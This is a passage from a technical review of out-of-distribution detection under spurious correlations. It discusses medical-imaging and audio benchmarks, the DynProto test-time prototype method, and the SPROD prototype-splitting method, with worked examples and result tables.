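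Rejecting a minority bird, such as a waterbird on land, is useful if the classifier would have mislabelled it, because the picture goes to a person instead. If the classifier would have labelled the bird correctly, the rejection only wastes the person's time. In the two-axis model, moderate correlations produce needless rejections and strong ones produce useful rejections, but a full-spectrum AUROC counts both as mistakes.

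### Medical images and recordings

Medical imaging is a practical example of this problem, because images of the same disease can come from different scanners. Yang and colleagues trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They used 375 X-rays from two other sources to test known classes under changed conditions. The unknown images included 200 bone X-rays and 544 CT scans.

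At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known X-rays, Mahalanobis distance accepted all of the bone X-rays and 99.4% of the CT scans. Its AUROCs were 78.7% and 81.2%, so it ranked most pairs correctly, but a small share of the known X-rays must have had very low scores. Those X-rays probably came from the other two sources, although the paper does not report scores by hospital. Softmax confidence did much worse on the CT scans, with an AUROC of 11.3%. SEM accepted only 14.5% of the bone X-rays and 2.2% of the CT scans.

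Other medical studies aim to detect altered images. According to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), methods based on Mahalanobis distance tend to detect changes of context well and changes of class poorly. This is nearly the opposite of what a system needs if it should accept known diseases and reject unknown ones.

*Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) studied MRI scans. Only one known test image fell more than one standard deviation from the training average, and it contained a motion artefact, a blur caused by the patient moving. Of 23 images with MRI artefacts, 18 also fell more than one standard deviation from the average. One known scan is weak evidence, but it is the kind of scan a distance-based detector would be expected to reject.

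The best network layer for detection also depends on the type of artefact. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, found this by adding synthetic artefacts to medical images and measuring Mahalanobis distance at different layers. A hospital that tunes its detector on one artefact therefore can't assume that the same layer suits another.

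The newest of these tests, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), alters recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Mahalanobis distance detected resampled recordings, shuffled channels and a changed reference electrode better than detectors based on the network's predictions did. But it did worse than chance on recordings put through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. The filtered recordings must have tended to lie closer to the class averages than the unaltered ones. A full-spectrum test would count this as a success rather than a failure, at least if the classifier still labels the filtered recordings correctly.

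*Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) describes a way to judge each rejection individually rather than by one convention for all images. The researchers train networks on images without a given artefact. For each test image that contains it, they make a copy with the artefact painted out and compare the network's predictions on the two. This shows whether the artefact misled the classifier, and so whether rejecting the image was worthwhile.

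Because the training images lack the artefact, this design can't test whether a prototype absorbs it. That test would need an artefact that accompanies one diagnosis in training, as a pacemaker might accompany heart disease. The detector could then be tested on patients who have heart disease but no pacemaker, and on patients who have a pacemaker and a disease absent from training.

### SpurAudio: familiar sounds on new backgrounds

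Sound recordings give experimenters tighter control, because they can add a background to a foreground at any volume. In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) mixed foreground sounds such as coughs with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells. They drew the sounds from five existing collections and assigned four background classes to each foreground class. In each five-second clip, the background is 8 decibels quieter than the foreground. Annotators scored 50,116 mixtures for clarity, and the dataset includes 16,378 of them.

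The benchmark tests few-shot classification, in which a system learns new classes from a handful of labelled examples. The simplest metric-based classifier, ProtoNet, averages each class's examples into a prototype and assigns each new clip to the nearest prototype. In matched tasks, the new clips have the same backgrounds as the examples of their class. In changed tasks, they have different backgrounds, which may also occur with other classes. Abu Ayoub and colleagues call the changed tasks OOD, but every clip belongs to one of the task's classes, so the benchmark measures classification accuracy, not OOD detection.

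The table shows ProtoNet's accuracy in per cent with five examples per class. Conv64 and ResNet12 are small networks, and the other four are large pretrained audio models.

| Backbone | Matched | Changed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 | 71.9 | 61.2 | 10.8 |
| ResNet12 | 79.3 | 68.9 | 10.5 |
| CLAP | 95.3 | 87.0 | 8.3 |
| AST | 95.9 | 87.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 94.7 | 85.0 | 9.7 |
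| AudioMAE | 93.1 | 80.0 | 13.0 |

Better backbones raised accuracy but did not eliminate the drop. With CLAP, the error rate nearly tripled, from 4.7% to 13.0%. Other metric-based classifiers lost between 4.6 and 12.4 percentage points of accuracy with Conv64. With a single example per class, ProtoNet lost only 2.3 points with Conv64 and 4.0 with ResNet12, but its accuracy started much lower. Abu Ayoub and colleagues suggest that extra examples may reinforce the background. Averaging the examples would have that effect because it preserves any background they share.

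Clips with no background were easier to classify than clips with a changed background, but harder than clips with a matched one. The matched background evidently helped the classifiers, so distraction from a new sound can't explain the whole drop in performance when the background changed.

The accuracy loss also grew as the background became louder. Volume corresponds to the strength of the spurious feature, not to the correlation rate r. In a harder test, every background among a class's examples also appeared in the new clips of all the other classes, so relying on the background would mislead. All methods lost more accuracy in this test than in the ordinary changed tasks.

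Plots of the embeddings show that clips with changed backgrounds move away from their own class's clusters. A detector with a distance threshold would probably reject some of them, though SpurAudio does not test this. Abu Ayoub and colleagues report that backgrounds mainly change an embedding's length and leave its direction largely unchanged. If that were the whole explanation, dividing embeddings by their length, as many prototype-based detectors do, would solve most of the problem.

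Their results show that ignoring length doesn't always help. Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost 6.0 points with Conv64, while a similar classifier that also uses length lost 12.7. But with ResNet12 and all four large models, Baseline++ lost slightly more than the other classifier, so direction must carry a good deal of background information in those networks.

Proto-LP had much smaller losses, only 1.5 to 2.6 points with the large models. It classifies all the new clips of a task together and spreads labels between neighbouring clips. Unlabelled test inputs can evidently help a classifier adapt to new backgrounds. But every input in these tasks belongs to a known class, whereas a detector that learns from its test inputs must also identify which of them are unknown.

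### Prototypes that hold across domains

One response is to train the backbone to rely less on context. HYPO, a training method from 2024, uses images of each class from several domains, such as photographs and sketches, and trains the backbone much as CIDER does, so that each class forms one tight cluster whatever the domain. If this works, a waterbird has nearly the same embedding in a forest as on a lake, and a new mix of the two backgrounds barely affects the rejection rate. HYPO is designed to classify accurately in new domains, so good results on that task would not show that it rejects unknown objects.

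The approach needs images of each class in more than one context. At r = 1, there are no waterbirds on land to draw towards the prototype. At r = 0.95, there are some, but a loss averaged over all images gives them only 5% of the weight within their class. Sampling the domains equally would help, but it requires domain labels.

Some cues may also survive the training, such as the background cue that was equally informative in both nature reserves. Even if the embedding is the same for lake and forest backgrounds, it may still change when the background is a car park. The training still does not require the backbone to encode a boat's mast.

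### Prototypes built from the test stream

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, leave the backbone alone and build prototypes for unknown objects while the detector is running. Their reasoning is that unknown objects mistaken for the same class often look alike, so the easy ones can help to catch the hard ones. The method works as follows:

1. An existing detector scores the first few batches. If an input's score is below a threshold, DynProto stores its embedding in a cache for the class that the input most resembles. The threshold is the 5th percentile of the scores of known training images.
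2. Each cache holds 30 embeddings and discards the oldest when it is full.
3. DynProto groups the embeddings in each cache into clusters and averages each cluster into an "unknown" prototype. The known prototypes are ordinary class averages of training images.
4. From then on, DynProto scores each input by its relative similarity to the two sets of prototypes, and uses this score to decide what to store.

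The score is

S(x) = A / (A + K·B)

where A is the sum of exp(similarity / τ) over the known prototypes, B is the same sum over the unknown ones, and K is 5. With ImageNet as the known data and CLIP as the backbone, DynProto had an average FPR@95 of 21.1%, against 33.7% for the best competing method.

The cache is the weak point because nobody confirms that a stored input is really unknown. The first threshold is deliberately set above the scores of 5% of the known training images. If these are mostly minority images, as in the example that opened this section, the cache fills with waterbirds on land. In a stream of known birds with a 10% minority, a batch of 512 would add about 26 of them, so three batches could fill the caches of both classes.

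Once such birds form an unknown prototype, that prototype lowers the score of every similar bird that follows. For example, with τ = 0.1, a waterbird on land scores 94% if its similarities are 0.7 and 0.6 to the two known prototypes and 0.3 to the only unknown one. If DynProto then adds an unknown prototype with a similarity of 0.9 to this bird, the score drops below 4%, and the bird becomes a candidate for the cache.

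The later threshold offers limited protection. For each batch, DynProto picks the value that best divides the scores into two compact groups. It divides even a batch with no unknown objects, and the split might well fall between majority and minority birds. This is an inference from the method's rules, and Wu and colleagues report no test that tracks minority or shifted known images.

They report that known images can contaminate the caches. When they filled caches in advance with low-scoring crops of known training images, the average FPR@95 rose from 21.1% to 22.5%. The increase was small, but there were only 800 crops, less than one for each of the thousand classes. A larger effect appeared when unknown inputs were rare. The table gives FPR@95 in per cent, with photographs of textures as the unknown inputs. NegLabel, the comparison method, uses a fixed list of words as its unknown prototypes.

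| Known to unknown inputs | 500:1 | 100:1 | 50:1 | 1:1 | 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | 44.4 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 42.1 | 58.8 |
| DynProto | 67.0 | 29.2 | 15.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| DynProto with added noise images | 39.0 | 25.4 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Wu and colleagues blame the poor result at 500:1 on the small variety of unknown inputs available to store. Adding images of random noise lowered FPR@95 to 39.0%, which they attribute to a lower threshold that keeps more known images out of the caches. Known images entering the caches therefore seem to be part of the problem. A detector in ordinary use may well see hundreds of known objects for each unknown one, so 500:1 could be the most realistic ratio tested.

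DynProto also did well on chest X-rays from the Valencia region, with an FPR@95 of 17.7%, compared with 50.3% for NegLabel. The unknown inputs were again CT scans and bone X-rays, but the reported test does not include the X-rays from the two other sources. Adding those X-rays to the stream and counting how many enter the caches would test the risk.

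## Splitting class prototypes to reduce the bias

In the two-axis model, a detector with one prototype for each of the four groups would separate every known bird from the empty lake. Building it directly would require labelling the background of every training image. SPROD (Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement), which Zohrabi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, avoids this labelling by inferring the groups from which training images ordinary class prototypes misclassify.

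### The algorithm

SPROD takes a pretrained backbone and a set of training images with class labels, and returns a list of prototypes, each belonging to one class. It doesn't change the backbone, and it needs no group labels, OOD examples or tuning. It works in three stages:

1. **Class means.** Average the unit-length training embeddings of each class c into p_c, just as the simplest prototype detector does.
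2. **Splitting by error.** Label every training image with the class of its nearest mean. Within class c, average the correctly labelled images into one prototype, p_c,corr. For each wrong class m, average the images of class c that received the label m into another, p_c→m. A type of error that never occurs gets no prototype.
3. **Reassignment.** Assign every image of class c to the nearest of that class's own prototypes, whether or not stage 2 labelled it correctly. Then recompute each prototype, once, as the mean of the images assigned to it.

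With P as the set of all refined prototypes, the score is

S(x) = −min_{p ∈ P} ‖z − p‖

The class of the nearest prototype also serves as the predicted label.

Zohrabi and colleagues explicitly base the method on the assumption that images of class c misclassified as m belong to a subgroup of c that shares spurious features with m. Under this assumption, a waterbird misclassified as a landbird using the class means is probably standing on land. The method includes stage 3 because some minority images are classified correctly in stage 2 and so remain in the majority average.

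### The refinement worked by hand

In the two-axis model with a = 1, s = 1.5 and r = 0.9, stage 1 again gives means of (1, 1.2) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.2) for landbirds. Stage 2 mislabels every minority bird, because each is nearer to the other class's mean, and labels every majority bird correctly. The waterbirds therefore split into prototypes at (1, 1.5) and (1, −1.5), and the landbirds into prototypes at (−1, −1.5) and (−1, 1.5). These match the four groups exactly, so stage 3 changes nothing.

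| Input | Distance with one prototype per class | Distance after SPROD |
|---|---|---|
| Majority bird | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minority bird | 2.02 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.04 | 1 |

FPR@95 drops from 100% to 0% and AUROC rises from 90% to 100%, even though the lake is now slightly closer to a prototype. The whole gain comes from covering the minority birds. The old threshold had to allow distances of 2.02 to accept any of them, while the new threshold can be anything below 1. If the old threshold were kept with the new prototypes, the detector would still accept every empty lake.

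Zohrabi and colleagues say the extra prototypes make the detector less likely to accept an OOD input because it shares a spurious feature with one of them. This happens in the model, but indirectly. Splitting reduces the lake's distance to the nearest prototype from √(a² + s²(1 − m)²) to a, so it brings the lake closer unless m is already 1.

SPROD can also improve the detector in a way that FPR@95 does not measure. At r = 0.96, the single-prototype detector already had an FPR@95 of 0%, because it met the 95% acceptance target while rejecting every minority bird. With SPROD, FPR@95 stays at 0%, but the detector can also accept those birds.

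### When the class means make no mistakes

With a weaker background, s = 1, and r still at 0.9, the class means are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). A waterbird on land, at (1, −1), is 1.80 from its own mean and 2.01 from the other, so it gets the right label. An empty lake at (0, 1) is only 1.02 from the waterbird mean, so the detector scores it as more familiar than the waterbird on land. But there are no classification errors for stage 2 to use, so every image of a class goes into p_c,corr. That makes p_c,corr the class mean, and SPROD returns the prototypes it started with.

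The same failure occurs at every correlation rate where the ranking is already wrong but no bird gets the wrong label (r from about 0.56 to 0.72 for s = 1.5, and above 0.625 for s = 1). At these rates, refinement is needed but doesn't happen.

Noise makes the result much less stark. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both coordinates in the s = 1 example, about 22% of waterbirds on land cross the boundary between the two classes, because the average one lies only 0.16 from it. Majority birds are seven standard deviations away and practically never cross. In a training set with 111 waterbirds on land, as in Waterbirds at r = 0.9, this produces about 24 errors, all from the minority.

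The few errors found in stage 2 are enough to seed a prototype for the minority group. Their average is about (0.79, −1.17), slightly off-centre because only the birds nearest the landbirds crossed the boundary. The other waterbirds on land are still far closer to this point than to p_c,corr at (1.00, 0.84), so stage 3 reassigns all of them to it in one round, and the recomputed prototypes are at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

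Oddly, less noisy embeddings can make SPROD less effective. With a noise level of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected number of errors among the 111 waterbirds on land is 0.1. Most likely there would be none, so the waterbird prototype would not move.

### The link to Just Train Twice

Zohrabi and colleagues took the idea of reading group membership from errors from *Just Train Twice*, whose method, JTT, retrains a classifier without group labels on the training images. JTT first trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training images that it labels wrongly into an error set E. It then trains a second network on a weighted loss:

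λ_up · Σ_{(x, y) ∈ E} ℓ(x, y) + Σ_{(x, y) ∉ E} ℓ(x, y)

Here ℓ is the loss on one image, and λ_up is how many times more each error counts. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 72.6% to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

JTT uses misclassified examples to change what a network learns, while SPROD uses them to place extra prototypes in a fixed embedding space. SPROD also groups these examples by the wrong label they received, whereas JTT puts them all into one set.

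The two methods also differ in how they make sure there are errors to use. A large network can memorise its training images, which would leave E empty, so JTT has to stop training the first network early. On Waterbirds, stopping after 40 to 60 passes worked best. Choosing that number requires a small validation set with group labels. Tuning JTT for average accuracy instead gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5%, below that of ordinary training.

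Two class means can't memorise thousands of images, so SPROD needs no early stopping and no validation set for tuning it. But if the class means make no errors, SPROD has no setting that would produce some, whereas JTT's users can stop training the first network sooner.

The JTT paper also directly measures how well a trained network's errors identify a minority group. On the original Waterbirds set, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. The published ratios imply that the error set had roughly 257 images, and that about 136 of them were waterbirds on water, a majority group. The paper attributes this to waterbirds being scarce in the training set (23% of the images). Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by six points.

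In SPROD, they would contaminate the p_c→m prototype for waterbirds. With these numbers, it would average 49 birds on land with 136 on water, so its background value in the model with s = 1.5 would be +0.71, on the *water* side. Stage 3 could still repair this. The prototype for correctly labelled waterbirds would be at about +1.48, so birds on water (+1.5) would move back to it and birds on land (−1.5) would stay. This optimistically assumes that the mislabelled birds on water are otherwise typical of their group. However, a nearest-mean classifier ignores how common a class is, so SPROD should produce fewer of these errors to begin with.

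### Errors that come from something else

Wrong labels are a more serious problem, because stage 3 can't remove them. Suppose a landbird on land is labelled as a waterbird. The image will be closest to the landbird mean, which is correct, but SPROD will count this as an error and group the image with the waterbirds on land. Reassignment then keeps it there because the background matches.

If 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land in the original Waterbirds set were mislabelled, 35 of them would join the 56 waterbirds on land. With s = 1.5, that group's prototype would then have a core value of (56 − 35)/91 = 0.23 instead of 1. An empty forest, with a core value of 0, would be 0.23 from the prototype, while a real waterbird on land would be 0.77 away. In general, the empty forest is closer than the real waterbird once mislabelled images make up more than a quarter of the group, which happens here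 at an error rate of about half a percent among landbirds on land.

The same 35 images would barely shift a single class mean computed from more than 1,100 waterbirds. Splitting concentrates them in the smallest group, where they do the most damage, so the refinement is most fragile where the bias is strongest. This matters for CelebA, whose labels are known to contain errors. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* notes that many methods that repair classifiers by retraining only their last layer are also susceptible to noisy labels, and proposes a correction that spreads labels between neighbouring examples. A similar correction might help SPROD, but it could also relabel a genuine waterbird on land whose neighbours are mostly landbirds.

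Hard examples are another source of misleading errors, especially when the background correlation is weak. Suppose r = 0.5, s = 1.5, and the core value varies between birds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Background no longer affects the class means, so the only errors are the 2% of birds whose bodies look more like the other class. After stage 3, the second waterbird prototype sits at about (0.17, 0), close to the region between the classes where unknown objects fall. The empty lake's distance drops from 1.80 to 1.51, while a typical bird's stays at about 1.50. In this example, the refinement removes nearly all of the gap that a single prototype per class provided.

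The assumption also fits poorly when a cue appears in only one class, as with most of Spurious ImageNet. Suppose 90% of hummingbird pictures contain a feeder and no other class has one. Suppose also that each class has its own core axis, on which its images have a value of 1, and that the feeder has a value of 1.5 when present and 0 when absent. A hummingbird without a feeder is then 1.35 from its class mean and 1.41 from any other, so it gets the right label. A feeder with no bird is 1.01 from the hummingbird mean, so it wrongly ranks as more in-distribution than the hummingbird without a feeder. The missing feeder doesn't make the bird resemble any particular other class, so classification errors don't reveal the group of hummingbirds without feeders.

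SPROD needs class labels to compute class means and identify classification errors, which Zohrabi and colleagues name as a limitation. It also needs some minority images, since at r = 1 there is no minority group to recover.

### Too many prototypes, or too few

In SPROD, a class can have one prototype for its correctly classified images and one for the images mistaken for each of the other C − 1 classes, so C classes can produce up to C² prototypes. The number of prototypes per class depends on which mistakes occur, with no minimum group size, whereas in Peng and colleagues' APEX it depends on how well mixtures of different sizes fit the class.

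The groups are likely to be tiny in datasets with many classes. The smallest class in Animals MetaCoCo, crabs, has 371 images. If the class-mean prototypes mislabelled a fifth of them, those 74 images would be split among up to 23 error types, which could leave about three images per prototype.

An average of three embeddings is noisy. If we add 2,046 coordinates of independent noise, each with a variance of 0.04, to the example with s = 1.5 and r = 0.9, every squared distance grows by about 82. This is harmless because it affects all inputs alike. But a prototype averaged from n images has noise of its own, which adds a further 82/n. For a group of 10, this adds 8.2 to a new bird's squared distance, while the empty lake is only 1 further out before this noise is added. By this calculation, a group of fewer than about 20 images gains nothing from its own prototype, because new waterbirds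 on land are on average still closer to the prototype for landbirds on land. The group needs more than about 80 images before its new birds are, on average, closer to a prototype than the empty lake is.

Stage 3 has the same weakness. In the s = 1 example, the 24 mislabelled waterbirds had to attract the rest of their group. With the extra coordinates, this would take a seed of about 25 images, so 24 might or might not be enough.

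These numbers are probably too pessimistic. Zohrabi and colleagues found that detection on Waterbirds still worked well with only a handful of images per minority group, so the noise in real embeddings must be smaller or less independent than the calculation assumes. The calculation still suggests setting the threshold on images not used to build the prototypes, because a training image from a tiny group has helped to place its own prototype and so looks more familiar than a new image from the same group would.

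With only two classes, there may be too few prototypes. UrbanCars has four groups per class, but SPROD can form at most two prototypes for each class. Suppose the scene and the second object are equally strong cues, each with s = 1.5. A country car with one country cue and one urban cue is classified correctly, because the cues cancel and the label depends on the car. Only the 10 country cars with two urban cues are misclassified, and they get a separate prototype. The 380 country cars with mixed cues stay grouped with the majority, at a distance of 2.86 from the nearest prototype. A picture with two country cues and no car is closer, at 1.02.

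The split works much better if the scene is the stronger cue, at 1.5 against 0.5 for the object. The class means then mislabel all 200 country cars on urban scenes. After the split, every country car is within 0.95 of a prototype, and the carless picture is 1.00 from the nearest one. SPROD did well on UrbanCars, so real embeddings may be closer to this case.

### K-means and repeated reassignment

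If what matters is having several prototypes per class, an ordinary clustering method might do just as well. K-means splits the images of a class into K clusters by assigning each image to its nearest centre, moving each centre to the mean of its images, and repeating until nothing changes. Zohrabi and colleagues tested a rough substitute for PALM that uses K-means, but it takes its K from SPROD, so it isn't a fully independent alternative. They also tested a version of SPROD that starts from stage 2 and repeats stage 3 until the prototypes stop moving.

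K-means looks for the split that most reduces the spread within clusters, without using classification errors. In the model with s = 1.5 and r = 0.95, separating the waterbirds on land from the rest reduces the average squared distance by 0.43. Cutting the class in half along some other axis with variance v reduces it by about 0.64v, if the values follow a bell curve. The other cut is therefore better by k-means's criterion whenever v exceeds about 0.67. Pelicans and mallards are both waterbirds but look very different, so k-means might well separate large birds from small ones and leave the backgrounds mixed. This happens more easily when the minority is rarer. SPROD's split depends on confusion between classes, so variation that never leads to a wrong label doesn't affect it.

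That advantage disappears when there are no useful errors. In the s = 1 example without noise, K-means with two clusters would find the two backgrounds, since nothing else varies within a class. The version that Zohrabi and colleagues tested would not, because it would have used the number of clusters given by SPROD, which is one in this case. Fixing K at two or more would therefore handle a case that SPROD misses, but the user would have to choose K.

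Repeating stage 3 has less predictable effects. When the groups are well separated, the first pass finds them and further passes change nothing. When they overlap, each pass makes the result depend less on the errors and more on whatever varies most within the class. This would help with the hard birds at r = 0.5, where the background varies far more than the birds' bodies. Any slight difference in background between the two prototypes would grow with each pass until one represented water and the other land. But if the minority is rare and the class varies a lot in other ways, further passes could pull a prototype away from the group it had correctly found.

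JTT also has a step that can be repeated. Recomputing its error set every 10 passes through the data cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1%, and doing so every 20 passes cut it to 72.1%, while recomputing it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. The parallel with SPROD is loose, because JTT's repeated step collects new errors from a network that is already being corrected, while SPROD's only regroups images by distance.

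In Zohrabi and colleagues' comparison, the error-based split with a single reassignment did slightly better on the three strongly correlated datasets, but the average AUROCs of all three versions were within a point of each other. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several prototypes per class, and less from using errors to place them.

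## What splitting the prototypes gains

Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with 11 older post-hoc detectors on the five spurious benchmarks. All the detectors used the same frozen ResNet-50, and each test was repeated with five random seeds. SPROD had an average AUROC of 85.0% and an average FPR@95 of 49.1%. KNN came second on both measures, with 80.3% and 58.4%. (In the NeurIPS abstract, Zohrabi and colleagues put the gains at 4.8 and 9.4 points instead of 4.7 and 9.3, presumably because of rounding.)

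| Dataset | SPROD's AUROC | Best older AUROC | SPROD's FPR@95 | Best older FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.8 | 98.6 (KNN) | 4.7 | 4.8 (KNN) |
| CelebA | 61.6 | 57.8 (Mahalanobis) | 93.7 | 94.4 (KNN) |
| UrbanCars | 97.4 | 91.8 (Mahalanobis) | 19.0 | 39.0 (Mahalanobis) |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 82.1 | 81.9 (relative Mahalanobis) | 70.1 | 79.9 (KNN) |
| Spurious ImageNet | 85.3 | 85.2 (GradNorm) | 58.0 | 52.6 (SHE) |

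SPROD has the highest AUROC on every dataset, but on three of them it leads by 0.2 points or less. Much of its average advantage comes from never doing badly on a dataset where another detector does well. Choosing the best older detector for each dataset would give an average AUROC of 83.1%, two points below SPROD. In practice nobody knows in advance which detector will be best, so SPROD's consistency is useful, but it is a different kind of gain from catching unknown inputs that all the older methods miss.

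The clearest gain of that second kind is on UrbanCars, where SPROD accepts about half as many of the pictures without cars as Mahalanobis distance does. But on Spurious ImageNet, SPROD has a higher FPR@95 than three older detectors, SHE, GradNorm and ReAct (which limits unusually large values in the embedding).

SPROD and KNN are nearly tied in accuracy on Waterbirds, but SPROD stores at most four points, while KNN stores every training image. Their AUROCs differ by 0.2 points, and both standard deviations round to 0.0. These small deviations are weak evidence that the difference would hold on new photographs, because no step of SPROD is random once the backbone and training images are fixed, so repeating the run mostly repeats the same calculation.

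SPROD still does little better than chance on CelebA. Its FPR@95 is 93.7%, and a detector that accepted 95% of all images at random would have one of 95%. In the two-axis model, splitting the prototypes brings minority images closer to a prototype but leaves the unknown image at a distance a, the strength of the core feature. If the embedding records little about hair colour compared with everything else that varies between faces, a is small, and moving the prototypes can't do much about it. This may explain the result, as could the doubtful definition of an unknown input in CelebA.

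SPROD's gain on CelebA is a little larger when measured by precision, the share of accepted images that really are known. Averaged over thresholds, its precision is 40.6%, compared with 30.2% for Mahalanobis distance. SPROD is therefore better at putting known faces at the top of the ranking, even though it hardly helps at the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

The result on Animals MetaCoCo is hard to judge. SPROD's FPR@95 is 9.8 points lower than KNN's, but the paper gives SPROD's standard deviation as 12.0 points in one table, 1.2 in another and 0.0 in a third. With the largest value and the matching one for KNN, the gap would be less than 1.5 times its standard error if the runs were independent. Zohrabi and colleagues created this benchmark, but it doesn't appear to favour their method, since SPROD's lead over KNN in average AUROC rises to 5.4 points without it.

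### How much the refinement contributes

SPROD differs from the older detectors in measuring distances to averages of unit-length embeddings and in splitting those averages. To isolate the effect of splitting, Zohrabi and colleagues stopped the algorithm after each of its three stages and tested the resulting prototypes on Waterbirds at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, with ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. They present the results as charts without exact figures.

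Plain class means did well, especially at r = 0.5. All three versions got worse at r = 0.9, but the full method held up best, roughly as expected if the refinement corrects a bias that grows with the correlation. Zohrabi and colleagues also conclude that plain class means are a competitive baseline that researchers have somewhat overlooked.

Unfortunately, with ResNet-50, SPROD's lead over KNN is smallest on Waterbirds, at only 0.2 points. The lead is 6.3 points on UrbanCars and 7.9 on Spurious ImageNet, but the main comparison on the five datasets has no row for plain class means, so either lead could come largely from the splitting or largely from the simple distance to an average. Adding that row would probably be the most useful extension of the experiment, and it would take almost no extra work because SPROD already computes the class means.

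The comparison with K-means tests only whether it matters how the classes are split. The table gives AUROC for each dataset, followed by the two averages.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average AUROC | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 85.0 | 49.1 |
| Reassignment repeated until stable | 98.5 | 59.1 | 97.1 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 49.7 |
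| K-means | 98.3 | 57.3 | 96.8 | 82.8 | 85.9 | 84.2 | 49.3 |

SPROD's lead of 0.8 points over K-means comes entirely from CelebA. On the other four datasets, both versions average about 91%. K-means also beats KNN by almost four points, so most of SPROD's lead over KNN doesn't depend on using classification errors to place the prototypes.

The split by errors helps most on CelebA, which is surprising because the wrong labels there should damage this kind of split more than any other. Either the mislabelled portraits are too few or too scattered to matter, or gender is a strong enough cue in the errors to outweigh them.

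On Spurious ImageNet, K-means has a slightly higher AUROC than SPROD and a lower FPR@95 (56.4% compared with 58.0%). This result is easier to understand, because most of the dataset's cues belong to a single class and classification errors don't reveal the images that lack them, but K-means doesn't need such errors.

### Results with ten backbones

Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the comparison with nine other pretrained backbones. The figures below are averages over the five datasets. For each backbone, the best older detector is the one with the highest average AUROC, and it also has the lowest average FPR@95.

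| Backbone | SPROD's AUROC | Best older AUROC | SPROD's FPR@95 | Best older FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.0 | 77.7 (KNN) | 53.1 | 64.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 83.2 | 78.6 (KNN) | 54.6 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 80.3 (KNN) | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 85.9 | 79.9 (KNN) | 46.6 | 57.3 |
| DINOv2-S | 87.2 | 83.1 (Mahalanobis) | 43.0 | 51.4 |
| ViT-S | 85.1 | 82.9 (Mahalanobis) | 51.1 | 61.9 |
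| Swin-B | 90.1 | 84.9 (SHE) | 35.3 | 46.4 |
| DeiT-B | 84.6 | 81.8 (SHE) | 55.1 | 66.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.8 | 86.1 (KNN) | 35.2 | 46.9 |
| BiT-R50x1 | 87.1 | 84.2 (Mahalanobis) | 42.9 | 48.4 |

SPROD had the highest AUROC with every backbone, by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaged over all ten backbones, its AUROC was 86.1%, against 80.7% for KNN, and its FPR@95 was 46.6%, against 58.5%. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the best older detector varies by backbone and SPROD beats it each time. The ten results aren't independent, though, since they all use the same five datasets and half of the backbones are ResNet variants.

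KNN with ConvNeXt-B has a higher average AUROC and a lower FPR@95 than SPROD with ResNet-50, so switching to the larger backbone may help as much as switching detectors. Someone with enough compute for the larger network can do both.

At least one older detector has a higher AUROC than SPROD in 14 of the 50 combinations of backbone and dataset. Twelve of these are on Animals MetaCoCo or Spurious ImageNet, the two datasets with many classes. With ConvNeXt-B on Animals MetaCoCo, for example, SPROD scores 92.0%, while ViM, which combines logits with information from the embedding, scores 94.7%. Zohrabi and colleagues write that SPROD is superior to the baselines in all their experiments, but this is true only of the averages.

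Even the gain on UrbanCars depends on the backbone. SPROD's lead over the best older detector there is 5.6 points with ResNet-50, 2.3 with Swin-B, 0.6 with ConvNeXt-B and 0.1 with BiT. With BiT, Mahalanobis distance and SPROD both accept 5.9% of the carless pictures. Stronger backbones may separate cars from scenery well enough for several kinds of distance to work, which would leave less for the refinement to fix.

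SPROD performs poorly on CelebA with every backbone. Its AUROC ranges from 54.8% with DeiT-B to 67.1% with BiT, and it accepts more than 91% of the bald men as in-distribution in every case.

### Training with few images

Minority groups are often tiny, so it matters how many images SPROD needs from each. Zohrabi and colleagues reduced the training sets of three datasets while keeping the correlation rate the same, and compared SPROD with KNN. Both detectors performed about as well as they did with the full training sets. On CelebA, both did better with fewer images.

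A second test used Waterbirds and CLIP's image network, at r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. With very few images per minority group, detection was slightly better at r = 0.9. But the comparison is uneven, because for each minority image, a class has nine majority images at r = 0.9 and only one at r = 0.5. Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that the additional majority images make the prototypes more stable.

With about four images per minority group, the order reversed. A class then has 40 images at r = 0.9 and eight at r = 0.5, so the balanced training set gave better detection than a biased one five times its size. When collecting data, adding a few waterbirds on land may therefore improve detection more than adding many waterbirds on water.

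The same test compared two ways of measuring distance, Euclidean distance and cosine distance, and found no difference between them. The geometry makes this unsurprising. For an embedding z of length 1 at an angle θ to a prototype p,

‖z − p‖² = 1 + ‖p‖² − 2‖p‖ cos θ

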